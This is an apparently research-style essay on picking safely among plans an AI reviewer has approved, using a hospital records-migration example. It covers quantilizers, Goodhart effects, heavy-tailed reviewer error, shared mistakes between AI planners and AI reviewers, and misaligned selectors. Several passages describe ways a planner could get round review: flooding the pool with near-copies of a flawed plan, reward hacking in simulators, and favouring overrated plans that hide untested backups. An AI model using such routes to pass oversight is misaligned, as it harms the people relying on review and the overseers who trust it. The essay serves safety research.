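According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. For approved plans, the natural base distribution is a random draw from the pool, so a selector that draws at random from its 100 favourites among 1,000 plans is a quantilizer with *q* = 10%.

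The random draw is neutral, but the ranking that decides which plans enter it may not be. Taylor's guarantee limits how much harm the ranking can do. A random draw from all *N* approved plans gives each of them a chance of 1/*N*. A quantilizer chooses among only *qN* plans, so each plan's chance is either zero or 1/(*qN*), which is 1/*q* times as high as before. Adding up the chances of all the bad plans gives

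chance of a bad plan ≤ mean(*F*) / *q*.

With ten bad plans in 1,000 and *q* = 10%, the risk can rise from 1% to at most 10%. It gets that high only if all ten false approvals are among the 100 favourites.

The same argument works for harm, and nobody has to know in advance which plans are harmful or why. If a randomly drawn plan takes the hospital's records offline for 0.1 days on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% causes at most one day of lost access on average.

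Taylor also showed that no other selector gets more utility under the same guarantee. In a finite pool of *N* plans, if the cap has to hold whichever plans turn out to be bad, no plan's chance can be more than 1/*q* times what it would be in a random draw. A selector therefore gets the most utility by giving that maximum chance to its top plan, then to the next, and so on until the chances add up to 100%. This happens after exactly *qN* plans, so the best selector is a quantilizer.

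### What the cap costs

A quantilizer gives up some quality, because it usually doesn't choose the plan it ranks highest. How much it gives up depends on how the plans vary. If the quality of 1,000 approved plans follows a bell curve and 1% of them are bad, the trade-off looks roughly like this, with quality in standard deviations above the pool's average:

| Draw at random from | Most the risk can be | Average quality of the chosen plan |
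|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1% | 0 |
| The top 50% | 2% | 0.8 |
| The top 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
| The top 1% | 100% | 2.7 |
| The best plan only | 100% | 3.2 |

Drawing from the top 10% gives the hospital a little over half the gain it could get from the best plan. The cap becomes useless once *q* is as small as the false-approval share, because the top 1% contains only ten plans and all ten could be bad.

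The loss is much greater if one plan is far better than the rest. If only one plan in 1,000 would cure a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% chooses it 1% of the time. *When to use quantilization* argues, under its assumptions, that quantilizing works best when some actions are fairly common and much better than typical ones. Otherwise it is better to draw from the base distribution, which for approved plans means a neutral random draw.

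MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution. The cap on the chance of choosing a bad plan is the share of bad plans in the pool divided by *q*, so if 7.5% of the approved plans are bad and *q* = 10%, the cap is 75%. A planner could also raise the cap by filling the pool with variations on one bad plan. If it added 100 near-copies of one wrongly approved plan to the 1,000 plans and all of them passed review, 10% of the pool would be bad and the cap would rise to 100%. Whoever relies on a quantilizer therefore needs some control over what goes into the pool.

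Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices, because the factor of 1/*q* applies each time. Suppose the hospital would permanently lose its records only if it carried out a plan that disables the backups and then one that deletes the originals. If 1% of the plans in the first pool disable the backups and 1% in the second delete the originals, drawing one plan at random from each pool causes this loss 0.01% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% can cause it up to 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

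## A selector that shares the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who scores plans has already ranked them, so the hospital could carry out the approved plan with the highest score. A planner that chooses by its own ranking does nearly the same thing if training has given it standards close to the reviewer's.

A selector that shares the reviewer's judgement chooses among the approved plans using the same judgement that the reviewer used to approve them. With the simplest kind of error, this makes a bad choice much less likely, even though the error that helps an overrated plan get approved also raises its rank among the approved plans.

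### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a reviewer scores three plans that are all worth zero, and each score is off by a random amount that is as likely to be too low as too high, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three scores still averages 0.85, so anyone who takes the top plan and believes its score will be disappointed by that much on average. With 100 worthless plans, the average disappointment is about 2.5.

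Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens in general when people take value estimates at face value and choose the highest, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option often comes top partly because somebody overestimated it. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007. If one plan is far better than the others, it comes top whatever the errors are, so its rank is weak evidence about its error.

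In their Bayesian remedy, the reviewer starts from an expectation of how good plans usually are and pulls each score towards it, pulling harder on less reliable scores. If all the scores are equally unreliable, the ranking stays the same, so the hospital carries out the same plan but expects less of it. The curse therefore implies that people will overestimate the plan they choose, but not that they should have chosen another one.

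### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yudkowsky combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. Suppose people give an AI system a score *U* meant to capture their true values *V*. A system that searches for high *U* will tend to find options where *U* exceeds *V*, and a more powerful search will find more of them.

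This can happen even if the system isn't trying to exploit anybody's mistakes. Yudkowsky describes it as "neutrally optimizing" *U*, meaning that it pursues a high score whether value or error produced it. This differs from neutrality in the last section's sense, because ranking by score can change how much weight bad plans get. Ranking gives extra weight to overrated plans but also to good ones, so whether bad plans gain or lose weight depends on which effect is larger.

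Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. He also mentioned that it seems not to apply when score and value follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, because choosing the highest score is then still the best way to get high value.

### More error, fewer bad plans

Suppose each plan has a true value *V* and the reviewer's error is *e*, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The reviewer sees only the score, *V* + *e*. A plan is bad if *V* is below zero.

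Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any score. A plan that scores 1.41 has an expected value of 0.71 and an expected error of 0.71. Its actual value varies around that expectation with a standard deviation of 0.71, whatever the score, which gives these figures:

| Score | Expected error | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.41 | 0.71 | 15.9% |
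| 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.3% |
| 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.6% |

The best of 100 plans typically scores 3.55. The reviewer has overrated that plan by far more than it would overrate a plan scoring 1.41, but the higher-scoring plan is much less likely to be bad, because expected value rises with the score as fast as expected error does.

The fair comparison is still with a random draw from the approved pool. If the reviewer approves every plan that scores above zero, half of all plans pass and a quarter of those are bad. When 100 plans have passed and the selector takes the highest-scoring one, the expected error rises from 0.56 for a random draw to about 1.9, but the chance of a bad plan falls from 25% to about 0.5%. The selector's weights therefore covary positively with error but negatively with badness.

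A higher score never makes a plan more likely to be bad, as long as the error is independent of value and the error's distribution thins out quickly enough (formally, its density is log-concave). This holds even if value doesn't follow a bell curve.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would. Otherwise it has a *light tail*, as the bell curve does. If a plan's value and the reviewer's error both follow the same bell curve, a score of ten most likely combines a value of about five with an error of about five, because a ten in either alone would be much rarer. If the error has a heavy tail instead, such a score usually comes from a very large error on an ordinary plan.

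In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about hard selection. They model it as a random draw from all the plans that score above some bar, and raise the bar without limit. Both theorems assume that error is independent of value and that value has a finite average.

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense called subexponential) and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the selected plans falls back to the average of *all* plans.
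- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected plans grows without limit.

The table below compares the earlier error distribution with a heavy-tailed one, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. Value follows the same bell curve in both cases.

| Score | Chance of a bad plan, bell-curve error | Chance of a bad plan, heavy-tailed error |
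|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 15.9% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 3.55 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 22% |
| 20 | almost zero | 42% |

With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score makes a plan less likely to be bad up to a score of about 2.5, and more likely to be bad beyond that. If the reviewer approves everything above 1.41, about 18% of the approved plans are bad. The highest-scoring of 100 submitted plans typically scores about 5, and a plan with that score is bad 22% of the time, so choosing it is slightly worse than picking an approved plan at random.

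As selection becomes more extreme, the chance that the chosen plan is bad rises towards 50%, the share of bad plans among all those submitted, but never exceeds it. At that limit, the review no longer lowers the chance of choosing a bad plan. In the hospital's case, where 100 of the 1,200 submitted plans were bad, the chance would rise from 1% to about 8%.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reward models behave like this. They used a small model, based on Pythia 1.4B, to score 30,000 random strings of text. They used a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score similar strings and 16,000 passages written by a Llama model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A deliberate search for text that Starling would score too highly reached only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.33.

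This is mildly reassuring. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and both models are far weaker than current ones. Kwa and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments by other researchers, optimising hard for a small reward model's score eventually made the answers worse. This shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

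### When bad plans attract bigger errors

If the reviewer's errors depend on how good a plan is, even light-tailed errors can favour bad plans. In an example of Yudkowsky's, five of ten options are worth $10 each, and their estimates are off by about $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates are off by about $100. All the errors follow bell curves centred on zero.

Suppose a reviewer approves every option with a positive estimate. The five good ones almost always pass, and so do about two of the five bad ones. An approved option picked at random is bad 28% of the time, but the one with the highest estimate is bad about 90% of the time, because at least one of the five wild estimates is usually well above $10.

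Smith and Winkler's remedy does change the ranking here. A reviewer who knows which estimates are unreliable will discount an estimate of $90 from the wild group almost entirely and choose one of the good options. But a reviewer with a blind spot usually doesn't know that those estimates are unreliable.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases in which error depends on value. In one, value and error follow a joint bell curve. Let *a* be the variance of value, *b* the variance of error and *c* their covariance. For a high bar *m*,

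expected value of plans scoring above *m* ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If value varies more than error (*a* > *b*), the expected value keeps rising with the bar whatever the covariance *c*, because *c* can't be negative enough to outweigh *a*.

Without that assumption, the sign can flip. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and a plan that scores 2.83 is bad 78% of the time. But *a* + *c* is the covariance between score and value, so it can be negative only if the reviewer tends to give worse plans higher scores. Such a reviewer is no use even for approving plans. So with joint bell curves, a reviewer who is useful for approving plans can safely rank them too.

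Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that as the bar rises, the correlation between score and value *among the plans above the bar* shrinks towards zero, even though the average value of those plans increases. They call this benign. An auditor who examined only the top-scoring plans could find almost no link between score and value and wrongly conclude that choosing by score was pointless.

The result is much worse in their other case, where value is never negative and averages one, most plans are worth little, and the reviewer's errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse plans. As the bar rises, the expected value of the selected plans falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. In one version, plans that score above ten have an expected value of about 0.1. If a plan worth less than 0.5 counts as bad, about 39% of all plans are bad, compared with about 99% of those scoring above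 ten.

Independent heavy-tailed errors could at worst return the risk to its level before review, but here the selector does far worse than picking an unreviewed plan at random. Surprisingly, once the score threshold is high enough, a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. For plans that score above 20, the expected value is about 0.05 in the version just described, but only about 0.003 in one with a lighter tail. With the lighter tail, large errors are rarer but are stronger evidence of a poor plan.

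### A correlation measured on ordinary plans

The hospital could test its reviewer by asking experts to evaluate a few hundred typical plans. Even if the experts' ratings closely match the reviewer's scores, choosing by score may be unsafe, because the plan with the highest score may not be typical.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the measure is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Judged by commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

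"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a *correlated proxy* as a measure that correlates positively with the true goal in the situations that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary driving. All five of the paper's test environments had such a proxy, and in all five, optimising it without restraint gave worse results than the base policy. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, a system that learned to save money on insulin left patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

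A correlation can mislead even if the selector stays among the plans that the experts sampled. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on how well a selector does compared with the base policy. For a pool of plans, where the base policy is a random draw, it becomes

gain in value ≥ *rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²).

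Here *r* is the correlation between score and value in the pool, and *p* is how far the average score of the selected plans exceeds the pool's average. Both gains are in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the selector departs from a random draw. When the selector draws at random from *n* favourites out of *N* plans, χ² equals (*N* − *n*)/*n*, the same fraction that appeared in Meng's formula.

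If a reviewer's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 with value, a selector that draws from the top 10% gains at least 0.5 standard deviations of value on average. If it draws from the top 1%, the formula guarantees only that the average loss is no more than 1.8 standard deviations. This worst case may be very unlikely, but a correlation of 0.9 doesn't rule it out.

The limit disappears when the selector can choose plans that never occur under the base policy. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation gives no information about such plans, whose true value could therefore be arbitrarily low. For example, a reviewer's excellent record on routine computer migrations is not evidence of how well they would judge a method that no hospital has tried.

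The remedies all limit how far the selector strays from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a system for reaching situations that are rare under that policy. With a well-chosen penalty, their cars roughly halved the time lost to commuting compared with ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues train the system against the worst true goal that would still fit the measured correlation, which gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. They also found that systems trained by the earlier method sometimes entered situations the base policy never reached, because the component that estimates how unusual a situation is hadn't had enough training. Quantilizers work on a similar principle. All these methods give up some of the benefit of unusual plans that are better.

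### AI planners and AI reviewers

If an AI system reviews another AI system's plans, the two may make the same mistakes without any intent to mislead. Many models learn from similar text through similar training, so they may well pick up the same misconceptions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

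Using a different company's model as the reviewer only partly avoids shared mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often in their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

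Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Both errors affect the approved pool. Suppose an AI reviewer of this kind would get half of the questions wrong that a planner gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The reviewer then approves 30% of the planner's wrong answers, compared with about 17% if their wrong answers matched only by chance. If the planner is the stronger model, the reviewer also rejects many correct answers, which further raises the share of approved answers that are wrong.

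A judge that reads an answer and then decides whether it is correct might do better than one that just compares it with its own answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested judges of this kind, after first devising a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

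Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, since the better models were also more like the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

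In a separate comparison of 130 models from different developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI reviewers will be worst at catching the mistakes that remain as planners improve. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to long plans. The models in both studies date from around 2024 or earlier.

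### How strong the evidence of shared mistakes is

More recent measurements mostly show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models' mistakes were far from identical, but voting couldn't always pick out the model that was right.

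*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison with humans probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would give both the same error.

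*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models sometimes shared a wrong answer, but one comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result wasn't statistically significant. In Iyengar's tests of AI judges, too, a majority vote reduced false approvals on one set of questions, so the judges can't have shared all their mistakes there.

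Faulty questions may also account for some of the agreement. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because such questions would make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes. So it could explain part of the finding that better models err more alike, though it seems unlikely to explain the agreement among weak models.

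These studies show how shared mistakes get into the approved pool. None of them compares the planner's favourite approved answer with a random approved answer to the same question, so they don't show whether the planner then favours those mistakes.

### Ten plans that both overrate

In the hospital example, ten of the 1,000 approved plans are bad because they rely on an untested backup. An AI planner and an AI reviewer both score plans out of 10, and they share a blind spot for backups. Of the 990 sound plans, ten score 10, 90 score 9, and the rest score between 6 and 8. The ten bad plans each deserve a 4, but the reviewer scored them high enough to pass.

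The planner now chooses by its own scores. It may pick at random among the plans with the highest score, or among all those that score at least nine.

| The planner's score for the ten bad plans | Risk if it picks from the highest score | Risk if it picks from nine and above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (it doesn't share the mistake) | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

A random draw would have a risk of 1%. If the shared error raises the bad plans' scores only to seven, the planner still scores a hundred sound plans higher, so choosing by score is safer than drawing at random. If it raises them to ten, the bad plans make up half of the twenty tied for first place, and the risk is 50 times that of a random draw. So a shared error is most dangerous when a flaw makes a plan look *excellent*, as when an untested backup makes it look simple and cheap.

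A planner that doesn't share the mistake scores the ten plans at four and never picks them, so it acts as a second check on the reviewer's work even though nobody asked it to. If the planner shares the mistake, this check is lost, whatever score the planner gives the bad plans.

There is little evidence on how highly current models rank the mistakes they share, and it isn't reassuring. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both were usually confident in it, with average confidence of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. A planner that ranked its plans by confidence might therefore put some of these mistakes near the top, and a second model's confident approval would do little to warn anyone. Actually restoring the hospital's records from the backup would show the flaw, however highly both models had rated the plan.

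## A selector with goals the reviewer would not endorse

A planner that gives the ten bad plans their true score of four protects the hospital only if it shares the reviewer's goals. If its goals differ, it may notice the untested backup and disregard it, or never check, and choose one of those ten plans because it serves the planner's own goals.

A *misaligned selector* ranks the approved plans by goals that the reviewer would not endorse. The one considered here also has no information about the reviewer. Its ranking may depend on how good a plan really is, but among plans of equal value it doesn't favour the ones the reviewer overrates. There is an argument that its preferences alone are still enough for it to take advantage of the reviewer's mistakes.

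### How approval links low value to high error

The argument has four steps:

1. A plan passes review if its true value plus the reviewer's error is high enough.
2. A poor plan therefore needs a large error in its favour to pass, while a good plan can pass with a small one. So among approved plans, low value goes with high error.
3. The selector prefers plans of low value.
4. It therefore favours plans that the reviewer overrated.

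Statisticians call step 2 *Berkson's paradox*, or selection on a common effect. Talent and good looks may be unrelated in the general population, but if people need a certain amount of the two combined to become celebrities, the plainer celebrities will tend to be more talented. Value and error both help a plan to pass, so the less valuable approved plans will likewise tend to have larger errors in their favour.

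This holds for any distribution of error and value, as long as the two are independent among the submitted plans. If the reviewer approves plans they score above six, a plan worth five passes with any error above one, while a plan worth two passes only with an error above four. The average of all errors above four can't be lower than the average of all errors above one.

In the last section's example with bell curves, a plan is bad if its value is below zero, and the reviewer approves the 15.9% of plans that score above 1.41. Value and error are uncorrelated among the submitted plans, but their correlation among the approved plans is −0.67.

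This figure comes from looking at the sum of value and error, which is the score, and at the difference between them. With these bell curves, the sum and the difference are independent. Review removes all the low scores, so the scores of approved plans vary much less than before, but the differences vary as much as ever. If *k* is the variance of the approved plans' scores divided by the variance of all scores, then

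correlation of value and error among approved plans = −(1 − *k*) / (1 + *k*).

Here *k* is about 0.2, which gives a correlation of −0.67 between value and the reviewer's error among the approved plans. A selector that always prefers the worse of two plans ranks them by the negative of value. This criterion is uncorrelated with the reviewer's error before review, but has a correlation of +0.67 with it among the approved plans.

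Few selectors would have such a perverse preference, so the table below includes weaker ones. In each row, the selector draws at random from the tenth of the approved plans that it ranks highest.

| Criterion's correlation with value, before review | Its correlation with error, among approved plans | Chance of a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.67 | 79% |
| −0.3 | +0.16 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 8% |
| +0.3 | −0.16 | 3% |

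A random draw from the approved pool has a risk of 7.9%, so even a mild preference for worse plans nearly doubles it.

Review is still well worth having, because without it the selector in the second row would pick a bad plan 71% of the time instead of 15%. A stricter reviewer lowers the risk further, even though strictness makes the correlation between value and error stronger. In this model the false-approval share is always half the approval rate, so if the reviewer approves only 5% of plans, just 2.5% of the approved plans are bad. The correlation is then −0.76, but the risk from the exactly opposed selector falls from 79% to 25%.

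The argument's conclusion is correct, but the argument is longer than it needs to be. Bad plans are the ones with the lowest value, so a selector that prefers low-value plans favours them directly. This follows without knowing how value and error are related. By contrast, a selector that ranks plans by the reviewer's scores favours overrated plans but usually avoids bad ones.

The link with error explains why a misaligned selector can appear to be exploiting the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer overrates the average approved plan by about 1.1 points, and the plans the exactly opposed selector favours by about 2.1. The same difference appears even if the planner has no information about the reviewer, so an auditor who concluded from it that the planner had studied the reviewer's weaknesses might be wrong.

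### Goals that are merely different

The weak point is the claim that the selector prefers plans of low value, because a goal the reviewer would never endorse can still be unrelated to what the reviewer cares about.

If a planner secretly prefers plans written around a particular programming language, the hospital might object to it choosing on that basis. But if the language is unrelated to untested backups, the planner is misaligned but neutral, and its choice adds no risk unless review itself creates a connection, as it did when the reviewer skimmed cheap plans and read expensive ones carefully.

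Some selfish goals favour sound plans. A planner whose goal is to keep being used by the hospital has a reason to avoid plans that would fail embarrassingly. This protects the hospital only from flaws that would come to light and be blamed on the planner. An untested backup, for example, may go unnoticed for years.

To expect added risk from a misaligned selector, one therefore needs a reason to think that its goals pull against the reviewer's.

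### Plans that compete for the same resources

One such reason is that plans have to divide limited time and money. If a planner needs staff or computers for its goal, it has to take them from other uses, and it loses nothing by taking them from uses that its goal doesn't include.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but increasing any one uses up some of a shared resource.

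Their example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to five, for a total of 20. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

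Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute its goal mentions.

They point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. The loss grows without limit if two further conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition, because the robot keeps trading away things that people have come to value highly for more of something they already have in plenty.

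A reviewer changes this by protecting whatever they check. Suppose the hospital has 100 staff days for moving its records. The reviewer requires 40 days for the move and 30 for training, and doesn't check how a plan uses the remaining 30. The planner's goal is to spend as many days as possible on building a data-analysis system. A plan is bad if it leaves fewer than three days for testing the backup.

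If every split of those 30 days between analysis and testing is equally common among the approved plans, 10% of the plans are bad. These are also the 10% with the most time for analysis, so a planner that draws from the tenth it ranks highest always picks a bad plan. The result is less extreme if the days can also go to something harmless, such as redecorating the offices. If every three-way split is equally common, 19% of the approved plans are bad, compared with 53% of the tenth the planner ranks highest.

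Partial review can strengthen the link between what the planner wants and the flaw that the reviewer misses. Submitted plans could take extra days for analysis from training, from the move itself or from testing. The reviewer rejects plans that take them from training or the move, so in the remaining plans the extra days tend to come from testing.

This seems to me to be a good reply to the point about unrelated goals, but only for some goals.

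A preference for one supplier over another at the same price does not reduce the resources available for testing, but goals that need staff time, money or computing power are much less likely to be harmless.

The model also assumes a robot that can reach any feasible state and pursues its goal as far as possible. A selector can only choose from the approved pool, so it can't pick a plan that skips testing if the planner never wrote one. In the recommendation example, total benefit rises at first and falls only later, so a planner that pursues its goal mildly may do no harm. Competition for resources is therefore a good reason to expect some conflict between a planner's goals and a reviewer's, but it doesn't show how strong the conflict will be.

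Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain it makes is a real gain, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The person can also update the robot's goal at regular intervals so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. Updating guarantees improvement if the robot works slowly enough and never wastes resources. If it may waste them, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A hospital reviewer could similarly update the checklist whenever plans start to economise on something new.

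*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work alongside Taylor's on quantilizers, as research on limiting how hard a system optimises.

### Bonds with the same rating

American insurers choose bonds under rules that work much like a review. Regulators sort corporate bonds into six classes by credit rating, and an insurer must hold more capital against bonds in the riskier classes. It needs 30 cents of capital for every $100 of bonds rated AAA, AA or A, 96 cents for BBB bonds, and $16.96 for CCC bonds.

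Bonds in the same class have the same capital requirement but differ in risk. Ratings change slowly and leave out some risks that investors know about and want payment for. An insurer that simply wants a higher yield will therefore tend to pick the riskier bonds in each class.

*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) tested this using records of corporate bond holdings from 2004 to 2010. It compared insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which don't face capital requirements based on ratings. Overall, insurers preferred the safer classes. But among bonds rated BBB or better before the financial crisis, insurers held 63% of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter and 86% in the highest-yielding quarter.

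Insurers must hold more capital against bonds rated BBB than against the others, which could distort the comparison. In a later summary, Becker and Ivashina looked only at bonds rated A or better, which all have the same capital requirement. The insurers' share still rose with yield, from 72% in the lowest-yielding quarter to 88% in the highest.

The extra yield came with extra risk. Becker and Ivashina used the price of insurance against default as a second measure of what investors thought of each bond. Among bonds rated A or better, the quarter that was cheapest to insure against default had a 1% chance of a downgrade to a lower class in the next three months, compared with 6% for the most expensive quarter. The bonds that insurance companies favoured didn't earn more than the others, but their monthly returns varied nearly twice as much. Insurance companies whose bonds had offered higher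 yields before the crisis also lost more of their stock-market value during it.

The evidence is against an alternative explanation, that insurers were good at spotting bargains. If they were, they should have earned higher returns and found bargains among low-rated bonds too, where Becker and Ivashina saw no such pattern. The preference for high yields also disappeared during the crisis and came back in the second half of 2009.

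*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* found that insurers facing the same ratings chose different bonds. Those with less spare capital bought higher-yielding bonds within the top two classes. Among insurers listed on the stock market, those with large shareholders, who can monitor managers closely, bought lower-yielding ones. The reviewer's mistakes were the same for all of them, which suggests that the choices differed because the selectors' goals did. These findings rely on fairly few companies, though.

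Insurers know the capital rules well and may know what ratings miss, so they aren't a pure case of a selector that knows nothing about its reviewer. The market also ties their goal unusually closely to risk, because investors demand higher yields from riskier bonds. An AI planner's goals need not have any such link to the flaws in its plans. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) makes the same conjecture about insurers' investments in bundled corporate loans, whose risk also varies widely within a single regulatory class.

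### Which plans to permit

A reviewer who knows what the planner wants can take it into account when deciding what to approve. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) works out how, in a setting where one person decides which projects are allowed and an agent with different preferences picks its favourite among the allowed projects available to it. The person can check the chosen project accurately, but can't see which others the agent could have picked.

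Their original motivation was merger regulation. Suppose a firm could carry out one of two mergers. The first would raise its profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The second would raise its profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 3, for a total gain of 8. A regulator who allows any merger with a positive total gain will get the first, because the firm prefers it, while one who allows only mergers that don't harm consumers will get the second.

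The drawback of the stricter rule is that it yields nothing when the second merger is unavailable. When that merger is available, the rule yields a gain of 8. If the first merger is always available, the lenient rule yields 6 every time, so the stricter rule is better on average only if the second merger is available more than 75% of the time.

In general, Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule sets a minimum benefit for the person in charge, which can vary with how much the agent gains. When the agent chooses from projects it already has, this rule forbids some good projects so that the agent might pick a better one. When the agent has to put its own effort into finding projects, the best rule may also allow some harmful ones, to give it a reason to search. An AI planner that searches as hard as people tell it to would not need this incentive.

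The reviewer in this model makes no mistakes, so there are no false approvals. A misaligned choice can therefore lead to a worse outcome even when every approved plan is sound, because the planner passes over better ones.

The same approach can help a fallible reviewer. In the staff-days example, suppose the reviewer knows that the planner wants time for data analysis and caps analysis at 20 days. If the remaining 30 days are divided between analysis and testing, every approved plan has at least ten days of testing, even though the reviewer never checks testing. But the reviewer also rejects sound plans with between three and ten days of testing.

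The reviewer could also approve middling plans only some of the time, and less often when the planner would gain more from them. This makes it riskier for the planner to hide a plan that the reviewer would like better.

All of these rules depend on knowing how much the planner gains from each plan. A regulator can estimate a firm's profits, but people may have little idea what an AI planner prefers.

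### When the person chooses last

A misaligned system can help people choose better than an aligned one would. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that shortlists options for a person, who makes the final choice. The person has a true ranking of the options but sometimes confuses them.

In one example, Alice chooses among three routes. One time in ten, she mistakes the second-best for the best, so on her own she takes the best route 90% of the time. A mapping service that shared her true ranking would show her the best two, and she would still confuse them. If the service wrongly ranks the worst route above the second-best, it shows her the best and the worst. She never confuses those two, so she always takes the best route.

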